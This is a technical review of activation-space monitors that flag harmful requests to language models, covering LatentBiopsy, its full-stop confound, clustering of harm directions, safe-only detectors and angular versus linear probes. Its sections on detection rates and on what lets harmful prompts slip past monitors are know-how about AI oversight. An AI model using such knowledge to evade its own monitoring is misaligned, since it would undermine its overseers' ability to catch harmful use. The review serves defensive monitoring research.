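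The detector's accuracy also doesn't show whether activations form one cluster or several. On documents that a language model had completely rewritten, it caught 92% of machine text at a 1% false positive rate. Logistic regression on the same averaged activations, without the learned vector or any vMF distribution, caught 89%, and both had an AUROC of 0.99. A linear rule evidently works well on this task, whatever the shape of the classes. The choice of model made a larger difference. The detector's AUROC was only 0.77 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.69 with Mistral-7B, and the norm measurements include neither model.

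Both studies could still be right about their own activations, partly because only one of them pooled tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues used a single token, whose activation reflects that token and its likely successor. Liang and Li's texts average 267 tokens, so they pooled about 67 tokens in each of eight layers, which cancels out much of what is specific to each token. In the earlier shared-mean picture with $k = 1$, pooling 67 tokens raises the cosine between two unrelated texts from 0.5 to 0.985. Many small clusters of tokens would merge into one tight cluster of texts. However, pooling would not remove differences in topic, because a text's tokens share its topic.

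The task also matters. To classify a text, the detector needs only the direction in which the two classes differ, and a rough description of each class may be enough to find it. Mudarisov and colleagues asked how many activations lie in a small region, which requires an accurate description of the whole distribution. A one-class monitor is closer to this second case because it has to model where benign prompts lie without harmful examples for comparison. Fitting the five families to averaged activations would show how much of the disagreement comes from pooling.

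### Directions for different kinds of harm

Harmful requests can be as different as scams, violence and invasions of privacy. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace looked for a separate direction for each of seven categories of harm in the activations of the open model OLMo 3 7B. They took 1,000 harmful prompts per category from the BeaverTails collection and subtracted the centroid of an equal number of Alpaca prompts from the centroid of each category. The directions were related but distinct. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs were close together, privacy was the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination fell in between.

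Maruyama and Pace repeated the measurement at 39 points in the model's training and found some of this pattern before training began. An untrained model has learned nothing about harm, so part of the structure must come from the wording of the prompts. The same directions separated harmful from harmless prompts at that stage with a very high AUROC. When they used a language model to reword the test prompts, the early AUROC fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy.

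Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, used finer categories of harm and found less variety. They trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly on attention outputs. In all layers but one, one axis accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probe directions. They also grouped the directions with k-means and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement averaged 0.0003, and the highest value in any layer was 0.072.

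This could mean that the model treats all harm alike. It could also mean that all 55 probes learned to tell one dataset from the other, because each was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten safe ones from Alpaca. Their average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out prompts from the same sources and 0.65 on prompts from other sources. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, the new probe was still about 87% accurate, so one direction did not hold all the information.

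Geometry is another reason not to infer clusters from such directions. If the benign centroid is at (0, 0) and the centroids of two kinds of harm are at (10, 2) and (10, −2), the directions from the benign centroid to the other two are nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.92. Yet the two kinds of harm form clearly separate clusters if the prompts of each lie within a distance of 1 from their centroid. When the benign centroid is far away compared with the distances among harmful prompts, all of those prompts lie in roughly the same direction from it, whether or not they form separate clusters. The finding of Shah and colleagues is therefore compatible with one harmful cluster or with many.

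A monitor with separate centres for each kind of harm comes closer to the question. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra*, built one for seven categories in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. For each category $k$ they normalised the centroids of safe and unsafe examples to get two unit vectors, $s_k$ and $u_k$, and scored a prompt's normalised activation $z$ by

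$$m_k = z\cdot u_k - z\cdot s_k.$$

Each score depends only on angles. Averaged over the three models, the AUROC for separating prompts that contained a given kind of harm from prompts that didn't ranged from 0.739 to 0.857 across categories. So direction carries some information about the kind of harm.

Wang and colleagues used these scores to decide how to steer the model towards a safe answer. Replacing the seven detectors and seven steering directions with one of each lowered the share of harmful prompts that got a safe answer from 93.8% to 88.0% in Qwen, from 92.7% to 87.9% in Llama and from 97.5% to 96.2% in Gemma. This result favours several centres, but the change affected both detection and steering, and better steering alone could explain the difference. People also assigned the seven category labels, and the activations might group differently.

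Results for harmful prompts differ. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) fitted a grid of connected centres to harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen models and found the prompts concentrated in several regions, while Llorente-Saguer reports a single, very compact harmful cluster in small Qwen models. The choice of prompts may explain the difference, since a collection with a narrow template will look compact. No published study seems to have clustered harmful prompts on the sphere and tested whether several clusters describe them better than one.

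### Local regions as a positional alternative

Clusters don't have to lie on the sphere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the whole activation space into Gaussian regions, each with its own centre and its own main axes of variation. The method, called a mixture of factor analysers, describes an activation in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon.$$

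Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre in the original, unnormalised space. The columns of $W_k$ are the ten axes along which activations in that region vary most, $z$ gives the activation's position along each axis, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each activation gets a responsibility for every region, as in a vMF mixture. If the regions were all round and we kept only the points on the unit sphere, the result would be a vMF mixture. Unlike a vMF mixture, the method uses norms and lets each region stretch along its own axes.

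Shafran and colleagues trained versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million token activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others were broad, such as one for films, whose axes separated genres. Gemma's regions tended to be narrow and Llama's broad, even with 32,000 of them. A wide theme such as emotions often extended over several neighbouring regions. Harmful requests might likewise extend over several neighbouring regions, without a single centre or boundary.

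Moving an activation towards a region's centre also steered the model's text, usually better than the features of sparse autoencoders, a popular method that breaks activations down into many fixed directions. This supports the idea that location matters, but the regions differ from those features in more than their use of norms. Shafran and colleagues did not compare the regions with a vMF mixture, so the regions' advantage could come from their local axes alone.

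The main difficulty for a monitor is getting enough data to fit the regions. In Llama-3.1-8B each region has about 45,000 parameters, far more than a few hundred harmful prompts can determine. Developers could instead fit the regions on ordinary text and then see which ones harmful requests fall into. But the regions describe individual tokens, so if a chat template ends every prompt with the same marker, regions that depend on the token itself can't tell the last tokens of different prompts apart.

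### A test on harmful requests

A decisive test would need several thousand harmful requests, because estimating one cluster's mean direction with an error of 8° took about 100 prompts in the earlier 1,024-dimensional example. The requests should come from several collections, and each kind of harm should appear in more than one, so that clusters caused by the source of the requests aren't mistaken for clusters caused by the kind of harm. Each request would need a benign counterpart on the same topic, with similar length and wording. The experimenters would record activations at several layers in a chat model and its abliterated version, using the same chat template. A cluster that disappeared in the abliterated model would probably have reflected refusal.

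The next step would be to fit the single vMF, the vMF mixture and the projected normal to the directions, choose the number of clusters on held-out collections, and compare the probabilities that the three families assign to the directions of new harmful prompts. To tell several clusters from one stretched cloud, the experimenters could draw artificial directions from the fitted projected normal, provided that it has a single peak, and cluster those too. There would be reason to believe in separate clusters if adding clusters improved the fit much more for the real directions than for the artificial ones, and if the same clusters appeared in different collections.

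Testing direction against position also requires comparing models on the sphere with models in the full space. Their probability densities have different units, so each directional family would need a distribution for the norm as well, as in the work of Mudarisov and colleagues. The experimenters could then let the norm depend on the cluster, or replace the whole model with local Gaussian regions. An improvement from the first change would mean that norms differ between clusters. Whether that helps a monitor would depend on the benign counterparts and on whether the monitor also catches more harmful requests at 1% FPR.

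## Can angle alone flag harmful requests when only safe examples are known?

Developers never have examples of every kind of harmful request, so a monitor that needs only safe examples would be useful. In March 2026, Llorente-Saguer introduced one called LatentBiopsy in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*. It measures a single angle, and in six small models it separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. But the harmful prompts all ended in punctuation, and almost none of the ordinary ones did. When Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation in a follow-up study, similar scores based only on safe examples separated the two groups only a little better than chance.

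### How LatentBiopsy works

LatentBiopsy starts from 200 ordinary Alpaca prompts and takes the activation of each prompt's last token at one layer. It then works in four steps:

1. Find the first principal component (PC1) of the 200 activations, which is the axis along which they vary most.
2. Measure the angle $\theta$ between each activation $x$ and $v$, a vector of length 1 along PC1.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the 200 angles, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$.
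4. Score a new prompt by how improbable its angle is under that distribution.

In symbols,

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{x\cdot v}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{(\theta-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} + \log\left(\sigma_0\sqrt{2\pi}\right).$$

The score ignores the activation's length. The last term is the same for every prompt, so the ranking depends only on how far the angle is from the safe average, whether above or below it.

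In the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, safe prompts have an average angle of 1.161 radians (67°) and a standard deviation of 0.272 radians (16°). Harmful prompts average 1.811 radians (104°), which is 2.4 standard deviations higher. A prompt at the safe average scores −0.38, and one at the harmful average scores 2.47. A prompt at 0.511 radians (29°), equally far below the safe average, also scores 2.47.

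The two-sided score avoids a weakness of the cosine monitor, which gives its safest possible score to an activation exactly along the reference direction. LatentBiopsy would put the same activation 4.3 standard deviations from the safe average and flag it.

### Results on six Qwen models

Llorente-Saguer tested the base, chat and abliterated versions of two small models, using AdvBench for the harmful prompts. The table shows the AUROC of LatentBiopsy and of the cosine to the safe centroid for distinguishing these from ordinary Alpaca prompts.

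| Model | LatentBiopsy | Cosine to centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 0.964 | 0.914 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 0.950 | 0.919 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, abliterated | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 0.959 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, abliterated | 0.937 | 0.941 |

LatentBiopsy clearly outperformed cosine in Qwen3.5. In Qwen2.5 the two methods performed about equally, and cosine did slightly better in two of the three versions. LatentBiopsy separated harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless prompts, which sound alarming, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models.

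Euclidean distance to the safe centroid was less consistent. Harmful prompts were farther from the centroid than safe ones at some layers and nearer at others, so flagging the most distant prompts would not work at every layer. This doesn't show that angles are better than distances, because a two-sided score like LatentBiopsy's could handle the same reversals if it used distances.

The method also needed little data. With 10 to 20 safe prompts, the AUROC at late layers was usually above 0.85. Adding more principal components lowered the AUROC by 0.033 to 0.063.

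Removing refusal hardly changed the results. The AUROC rose by 0.002 from the chat version to the abliterated one in Qwen3.5 and fell by 0.005 in Qwen2.5. Llorente-Saguer concluded that a model represents harmful intent separately from the mechanism that makes it refuse. That conclusion depends on whether the angle measures harmful intent.

The figures are probably too high, because Llorente-Saguer used the evaluation prompts to choose each model's layer, which was layer 20 in five models and layer 10 in the abliterated Qwen2.5. The bias is probably small, since several neighbouring late layers gave almost the same AUROC.

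A larger concern is false alarms. In all six models, the average harmful prompt was between 2.3 and 2.5 standard deviations from the safe average, and the harmful prompts differed little from one another. With an AUROC of 0.942, about 6% of safe prompts therefore look more suspicious than a typical harmful one. Judging from these published averages, LatentBiopsy would probably miss most harmful prompts if its threshold were set to flag only 1% of safe ones (1% FPR).

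### How compact is the harmful cluster?

Harmful prompts seem to form a very tight group when measured by angle. The table gives the average angle to PC1 and its standard deviation, in radians.

| Model | Safe average | Safe spread | Harmful average | Harmful spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 1.161 | 0.272 | 1.811 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 1.178 | 0.267 | 1.801 | 0.030 |
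| Qwen3.5-0.8B, abliterated | 1.175 | 0.267 | 1.802 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 1.819 | 0.188 | 1.357 | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat | 1.764 | 0.183 | 1.316 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, abliterated | 1.904 | 0.250 | 1.301 | 0.052 |

The angles for harmful requests vary five to nine times less than those for safe ones. Llorente-Saguer calls the harmful distribution near-degenerate, meaning the angles are nearly identical, and suspects that AdvBench's narrow sentence template is the cause.

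But random directions would have about the same narrow spread of angles. In $d$ dimensions, their cosines with any fixed axis have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and near a right angle the angle in radians varies by about the same amount. The expected spread is therefore 1/√1,024 = 0.031 for Qwen3.5 and 1/√896 = 0.033 for Qwen2.5. In five of the six models, the harmful prompts' spread is between 0.030 and 0.035. The harmful prompts do share a shift away from the random average of 90°, since their average angle in Qwen3.5 is about 104°. Beyond that shift, the narrow spread is no evidence that harmful prompts resemble one another.

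The contrast with safe prompts is also partly built into the method, because PC1 is the axis along which the safe prompts vary most. Suppose safe activations have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, while harmful ones have 1 along the first and 4 along the second. The two clouds have the same size and shape, but the harmful one looks four times tighter along the safe PC1, which is the first axis. The result would reverse if PC1 were computed from the harmful prompts instead.

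In an appendix to the LatentBiopsy paper, Llorente-Saguer ran something close to this test, fitting PC1 and the normal distribution to harmful prompts instead of safe ones. New harmful prompts then scored as more unusual than safe prompts at every layer of every model, so the score worked only after its sign was reversed. The appendix describes the harmful prompts as diffuse, although the main text describes them as extraordinarily compact. Both descriptions make sense if each class varies a lot along its own PC1 and little along the other's.

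This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, but later measurements are consistent with it. Across 12 models, Llorente-Saguer found that the PC1 of safe prompts and the PC1 of harmful prompts were 65° apart on average, with a range of 39° to 78°. In the chat version of Qwen2.5, the two classes also varied along about the same number of axes, with an effective rank of 32 for safe prompts and 31 for harmful ones. These measurements used max-pooled activations, so they are only indirect evidence about last tokens. Comparing the total variance of the two classes in the original data would show whether the explanation is correct.

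### Opposite rings, or one axis read from both ends?

Harmful prompts have larger angles to PC1 than safe prompts in Qwen3.5, but smaller ones in Qwen2.5. Llorente-Saguer describes these patterns as an outer and an inner ring, respectively, and leaves the cause of the difference open. The paper concludes that a monitor has to be two-sided because no one can know in advance which ring harmful prompts will occupy.

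However, PC1 is an axis, and neither end of it is special. If $v$ is a first principal component, so is $-v$, and which one the software returns has no meaning. Switching between them changes every angle from $\theta$ to $\pi-\theta$. The activation (3, 4), for example, is 37° from (0, 1) and 143° from (0, −1). Here is what happens to the Qwen2.5 averages when we reverse PC1:

| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Safe, published | Harmful, published | Safe, reversed | Harmful, reversed |
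|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.819 | 1.357 | 1.323 | 1.785 |
| Chat | 1.764 | 1.316 | 1.378 | 1.826 |
| Abliterated | 1.904 | 1.301 | 1.238 | 1.841 |

The reversed averages are close to those of Qwen3.5, where safe prompts average about 1.17 and harmful ones about 1.80. So the two families probably have the same arrangement, and their rings are opposite because the sign of PC1 is arbitrary. This too is an inference from the published averages. Choosing the end of PC1 that makes the average safe angle less than 90° would put the harmful prompts at larger angles in all six models.

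With that convention, a one-sided score should do at least as well on these prompts, because it would no longer flag safe prompts with unusually small angles. The sign of PC1 cannot explain why the Euclidean baseline changes sign, because distance does not depend on it.

### A full stop at the end

In the follow-up, published in April 2026 and revised in May, Llorente-Saguer reported that every AdvBench prompt ended in punctuation, always a full stop, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A rule based only on the final character would separate the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99, higher than LatentBiopsy's. XSTest prompts are questions, so they don't end in full stops either.

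LatentBiopsy is especially vulnerable to this because it uses the activation at the last token. Unless a chat template followed the prompt, every harmful activation came from a full stop, while the safe ones came from many different words. Base models have no chat template, and the base and chat versions of each model gave similar angles, which suggests that both received the prompts without one.

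A monitor that detected full stops would produce much the same results as LatentBiopsy. The harmful activations would vary little, because they would all come from the same token. The AUROC against XSTest would be perfect, and a few safe prompts would be enough to fit the monitor. Abliteration would barely affect it, since there is no obvious reason why removing refusal would change how a model represents a full stop.

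Changing one token can turn its activation far enough. *Latent Undertow* (2026) replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard in three models. A single typo turned the activation at that token by 43° to 56° on average and left its norm almost unchanged. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a last-token monitor is affected at full strength when the final token changes. In LatentBiopsy, the average harmful and safe angles were only 26° to 37° apart. *Latent Undertow* tested typos rather than full stops, so this comparison shows only that a difference in one token could be large enough to account for the gap.

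### Results without the punctuation

Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models on prompts with the final punctuation removed, adding Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B to the two Qwen families. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the benign ones from Alpaca and XSTest. Two scores used only safe examples: the angle to the safe centroid, and the projection onto PC1, which depends on norm as well as direction. The baselines were a random direction and perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text.

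| Score | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle to safe centroid | 0.606 | 0.770 | 1.2% |
| Projection onto safe PC1 | 0.665 | 0.760 | 3.7% |
| Perplexity | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.4% |
| Random direction | 0.641 | 0.741 | 7.8% |

On average, a random direction did better than the angle to the safe centroid. It was also the only one of the four to catch more than 5% of harmful prompts on any model at a 1% false positive rate, catching 7.0% in the base version of Llama-3.2 and 7.8% in the chat version of Gemma-3.

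The AUROC figures are biased upward for all four scores because Llorente-Saguer reversed a score's sign whenever it ranked harmful prompts below benign ones, so no AUROC could fall below 0.5. A safe-only monitor can't make this correction, because detecting a wrong sign requires harmful examples. Even with the reversal, a random direction shouldn't reach 0.641 by chance with this many prompts. It may do so because the harmful and benign prompts differ in ordinary ways such as length, which max-pooled activations partly reflect.

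The nearest thing to a direct comparison with the original study is the cosine or angle to the safe centroid, on AdvBench and Alpaca alone:

| Model | March, punctuation kept | Follow-up, punctuation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 0.914 | 0.582 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 0.919 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, abliterated | 0.917 | 0.643 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 0.951 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat | 0.951 | 0.580 |
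| Qwen2.5-0.5B, abliterated | 0.941 | 0.617 |

The follow-up is not an exact replication of LatentBiopsy, because it changed more than the punctuation. It used max-pooling instead of the last token, 100 safe prompts instead of 200, and layers chosen to suit a linear monitor. The abliterated Qwen3.5 also came from a different developer. The follow-up's angular score was one-sided instead of two-sided, and used the centroid as its reference instead of PC1.

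The new reference direction can't be the main cause of the drop, because the centroid had worked nearly as well as PC1 in the original study. LatentBiopsy also had an AUROC above 0.90 with about 100 safe prompts at most layers, so neither the smaller sample nor the choice of layer seems enough to bring it down to 0.6. That leaves the punctuation and the pooling as the most likely causes. Max-pooling preserved enough information about harm for monitors with labelled examples to reach an average AUROC of 0.98 on the same activations. But it could have added variation between safe prompts that hid the harmful ones from a safe-only monitor.

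To separate the two causes, someone would need to run LatentBiopsy unchanged on prompts without final punctuation. A second run with a chat template would also help, because every activation would then come from the same closing marker. Neither result seems to have been published.

The results against XSTest were stronger. In the chat and abliterated versions of Qwen3.5, the angle to the safe centroid separated all three harmful collections from XSTest with an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.971. But this may again reflect the difference between commands and questions. Against Alpaca, which, like the harmful collections, consists largely of instructions, the AUROC in the same two models was only 0.625 to 0.709. In the three Qwen2.5 models, the AUROC for HarmBench and JailbreakBench against Alpaca was between 0.500 and 0.557, which is close to chance.

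### Why a single angle can miss harm

A safe-only angle can miss harmful prompts even if the model represents harm clearly. Take the earlier vMF example with 1,024 dimensions, where safe prompts have cosines of about 0.6 with their mean direction and those cosines have a standard deviation of 0.017. Suppose that harm adds a vector of length 0.3 to a typical safe activation of length 1, at right angles both to the mean direction and to the activation itself. The new activation has length √(1 + 0.3²) = 1.044, and its cosine with the mean direction is

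$$\frac{0.6}{1.044} \approx 0.575.$$

The cosine has fallen by 0.025, about 1.5 standard deviations. If every harmful prompt shifted by this much and the cosines were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC would be about 0.86, and a threshold at 1% FPR would catch only about a fifth of the harmful prompts.

A monitor given the direction of the added vector would detect a much larger change. The harmful activation's cosine with that direction is 0.3/1.044, or 0.29, while the cosines for safe prompts have a standard deviation of only 0.025 around zero, so the shift is about 11 standard deviations. Measuring only the angle to the safe mean loses most of this shift, because that angle doesn't show in which direction the activation moved.

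PC1 has a similar problem if harm lies at right angles to it. Llorente-Saguer found that the difference between the harmful and safe centroids was, on average across the 12 models, 82° from the safe PC1. Since cos 82° is 0.14, only about a seventh of its length lies along PC1, which is also the axis along which safe prompts vary most.

### What other safe-only monitors achieve

Accounting for how safe prompts vary along each axis can greatly improve detection. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, using vectors from sentence encoders. Euclidean distance from the safe mean gave an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for this variation, gave 0.944. Because the vectors all have length 1, both distances depend only on direction, and a cosine monitor would also get 0.733. The gain could differ for a chat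 model's activations, since these vectors came from separate encoders and the texts were toxic rather than harmful requests.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested monitors built only from safe examples on the activations of six chat models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. One method uses a sparse autoencoder to turn each activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. The method then groups safe prompts into clusters and scores a new prompt by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, using only features that are often active in safe prompts. A second method adapts the autoencoder to each cluster and measures how badly it reconstructs a new prompt's activation.

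| Model | Distance to cluster | Reconstruction error | Mahalanobis | Labelled linear monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.982 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.983 |

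These AUROCs are much higher than the follow-up's one-class results, at least for the larger models. All three safe-only methods did worst on the smallest model, although the labelled monitor worked well there too. Model size may therefore partly explain why one-class angles did poorly in Llorente-Saguer's tests, which used only models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The prompts and scoring rules also differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to size.

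All three safe-only methods use position, including the strength of each feature, but they also use clusters or covariances, so their advantage over a single angle is not evidence that norm helps. Chen and colleagues also found that unsafe prompts were concentrated in a small subset of the safe clusters. Adjusting the scores separately for each cluster, with unsafe examples making up 1% of the data, brought performance close to the best achievable.

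## With labelled examples, does an angular monitor beat a linear or Euclidean one?

In the most direct comparison so far, angular monitors usually didn't beat linear ones. Llorente-Saguer's follow-up study fitted both kinds to the same labelled prompts in 12 small models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best linear monitor caught 80% of harmful prompts on average, and the angular monitor caught 61%. But the angular monitor did far better in the middle layers of one model family. The monitors also differed in more than their use of the norm, so the study doesn't show whether dropping it helps or hurts.

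### Three ways to fit a direction

Llorente-Saguer tested the monitors on the same 12 models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) and prompts used for the safe-only scores, with max-pooled activations and no chat template. Each monitor was fitted on 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, and another 50 of each were used to choose the layer. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts. It included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest, which were not used for fitting.

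The first monitor projects an activation onto the difference between the class means. Ranking activations by the difference between their squared distances to the two means gives the same order, so this monitor is effectively Euclidean too. The study includes no monitor that measures distance to a single centre, or to several centres per class.

The second monitor, the optimised projection, starts from the difference of means and adjusts the direction to raise the AUROC. The AUROC depends on a count of correctly ranked pairs, which changes in jumps and gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so Llorente-Saguer replaced it with a smooth approximation:

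$$\frac{1}{n_h n_b}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sigma\big(s(x_i)-s(x_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $s$ is the monitor's score, $i$ runs over the $n_h$ harmful prompts, and $j$ runs over the $n_b$ benign ones. A pair counts as 0.5 if the scores are tied, 0.99 if the harmful prompt scores 5 higher, and 0.01 if it scores 5 lower.

The third monitor, the optimised angle, has the same objective, but its score is the angle between the activation and a direction $w$ of length 1:

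$$s(x)=\arccos\frac{x\cdot w}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

It starts from the direction of the benign centroid, and a larger angle counts as more harmful.

### Results in 12 models

Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of harmful prompts caught at 1% FPR.

| Model | Difference of means | Optimised projection | Optimised angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.974 / 66% | 0.987 / 84% | 0.966 / 53% |
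| Qwen2.5, chat | 0.975 / 65% | 0.988 / 83% | 0.966 / 54% |
| Qwen2.5, abliterated | 0.961 / 53% | 0.981 / 72% | 0.945 / 36% |
| Qwen3.5, base | 0.987 / 83% | 0.987 / 84% | 0.988 / 82% |
| Qwen3.5, chat | 0.964 / 64% | 0.979 / 79% | 0.915 / 46% |
| Qwen3.5, abliterated | 0.958 / 58% | 0.974 / 75% | 0.902 / 42% |
| Llama-3.2, base | 0.974 / 68% | 0.980 / 82% | 0.977 / 72% |
| Llama-3.2, chat | 0.988 / 86% | 0.988 / 86% | 0.989 / 81% |
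| Llama-3.2, abliterated | 0.989 / 87% | 0.991 / 89% | 0.989 / 82% |
| Gemma-3, base | 0.969 / 71% | 0.970 / 71% | 0.963 / 54% |
| Gemma-3, chat | 0.979 / 76% | 0.981 / 77% | 0.973 / 61% |
| Gemma-3, abliterated | 0.977 / 72% | 0.980 / 74% | 0.971 / 67% |
| **Average** | **0.975 / 70.6%** | **0.982 / 79.7%** | **0.962 / 60.7%** |

The angular monitor tied on AUROC in the base version of Qwen3.5 and in all three versions of Llama-3.2. At 1% FPR, it trailed the optimised projection in every model, by 3 to 36 percentage points. It beat the difference of means only in the base version of Llama-3.2, and that result is uncertain because the share of harmful prompts it caught there ranged from 46% to 85% when Llorente-Saguer resampled the test prompts.

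The angular monitor did worst in the chat and abliterated versions of Qwen3.5, mainly because of XSTest's harmless questions. It separated HarmBench from XSTest with an AUROC of 0.743 and 0.734 in these two models, compared with 0.968 and 0.964 for the optimised projection. The plain angle to the safe centroid, which needs no harmful examples, reached 0.957 and 0.960 on the same prompts. But those figures come after the sign reversal described in the last section, so XSTest questions may have been farther from the safe centroid than the harmful prompts were. In that case, a monitor that starts from the centroid and treats large angles as harmful would tend to flag them.

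All the monitors did worse on harmful prompts from new collections. With Alpaca as the benign set, the average AUROC fell from 0.992 on AdvBench to 0.961 on HarmBench for the optimised projection, and from 0.980 to 0.935 for the angle. At 1% FPR, the share of harmful prompts that the optimised projection caught fell from 87% to 60%.

Linear monitors also do worse on some other kinds of harm. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained linear monitors on 500 examples per subject area. The monitors' F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were above 0.90 for finance, regulation and law, but in the 0.70s for implicit hate speech and much of the social media material. AdvBench is therefore an easy test, and the small differences in AUROC between monitors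 might not carry over to harder ones.

### The middle layers of Qwen2.5

Llorente-Saguer also fitted the three monitors at every layer. In Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3, both linear monitors stayed above an AUROC of 0.92 from the early layers onwards. In all three versions of Qwen2.5, they fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, while the angular monitor stayed above 0.95 throughout. The results in the table don't show this drop because they come from layer 22.

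One of the study's results conflicts with this pattern. In a separate test on the chat version, the optimised projection reached 0.968 at layer 12, apparently with the same extraction method. The drop may not affect every layer in that range, or the two experiments may have differed in some detail.

The layers where the linear monitors failed still contain information about harm. With last-token activations, the optimised projection reached 0.977 at layer 14 without a chat template and 0.991 at layer 12 with one. Max-pooling is therefore probably part of the reason the monitors failed.

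One possible explanation is the first token's massive activations, since max-pooling keeps the positive ones. Suppose one such entry is about 10,000 for every prompt, with a standard deviation of 100 that is unrelated to harm. Suppose a second entry averages 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1.

With 100 prompts per class, the class means of the first entry would typically differ by chance by about 14 (100 × √(2/100)), so the difference of means would point roughly along (14, 3). On new prompts, the first entry would add random variation of about 1,400 to the score, while harm would add only 9, so the monitor would do little better than chance. The optimised projection starts from the same poor direction and would be hard to improve, because most pairs of prompts would have such different scores that $\sigma$ is almost flat and provides little gradient.

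The angle from the first axis is roughly the second entry divided by the first. It would be about 0.0003 radians for a typical harmful prompt and within about 0.0001 radians of zero for a typical benign one. The 1% variation in the first entry would barely change the angle, which would have an AUROC of about 0.97.

Refitting the linear monitors without the first token in the pooling, or without the few entries that vary most, would test this explanation. If either change restored the AUROC, extreme entries would be the likely cause. If only normalising the activations restored it, variation in their overall length would be a better explanation.

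### Differences other than length

The optimised angle is close to a linear monitor. The arccosine falls as the cosine rises, so ranking prompts by their angle to $w$ gives the same order as ranking them by the projection of their normalised activations onto $-w$. If both monitors had been trained the same way, the study would have compared a linear monitor on raw activations with one on normalised activations. But their training differed in three ways, all of which may have put the angular monitor at a disadvantage.

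The first is that the angular direction starts from the benign centroid, which contains no information about harm, whereas the other starting point, the difference of means, already contains some. The optimiser moved the angular direction only 21° on average, and just 2° in one model, so it may have stopped before finding the best direction.

Even a small tilt of the reference direction can help a lot, though. In the last section's vMF example, harm shifted the angle to the safe mean by only about 1.5 standard deviations. Tilting the reference direction by 21°, directly away from harm, would increase the shift to about 7.

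The objective also works differently for angles than for projections. Differences between angles are usually well below 1 radian, where $\sigma$ is almost a straight line. A tie scores 0.5, a gap of 0.3 radians scores 0.57 and a gap of 0.6 scores 0.65, so doubling the gap nearly doubles the gain over a tie. The optimiser therefore mostly widens the gap between the two classes' average angles instead of correcting the pairs that the monitor ranks wrongly. Projections can differ by many units, so for them the objective is closer to a count of correct pairs. The difference of means is therefore a fairer comparison for the angular monitor, which beats it by about 10 percentage points at 1% FPR, roughly half its lead over the optimised projection.

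Llorente-Saguer chose each model's layer by how well the difference of means performed there, so the angular monitor might have done better at another layer, especially in Qwen2.5.

A clean test would fit the same linear monitor to raw and to normalised activations, starting each fit from the corresponding difference of means. In a similar test by Aparin and Gaintseva on toxicity and three other concepts, accuracy differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for harmful requests at a single layer.

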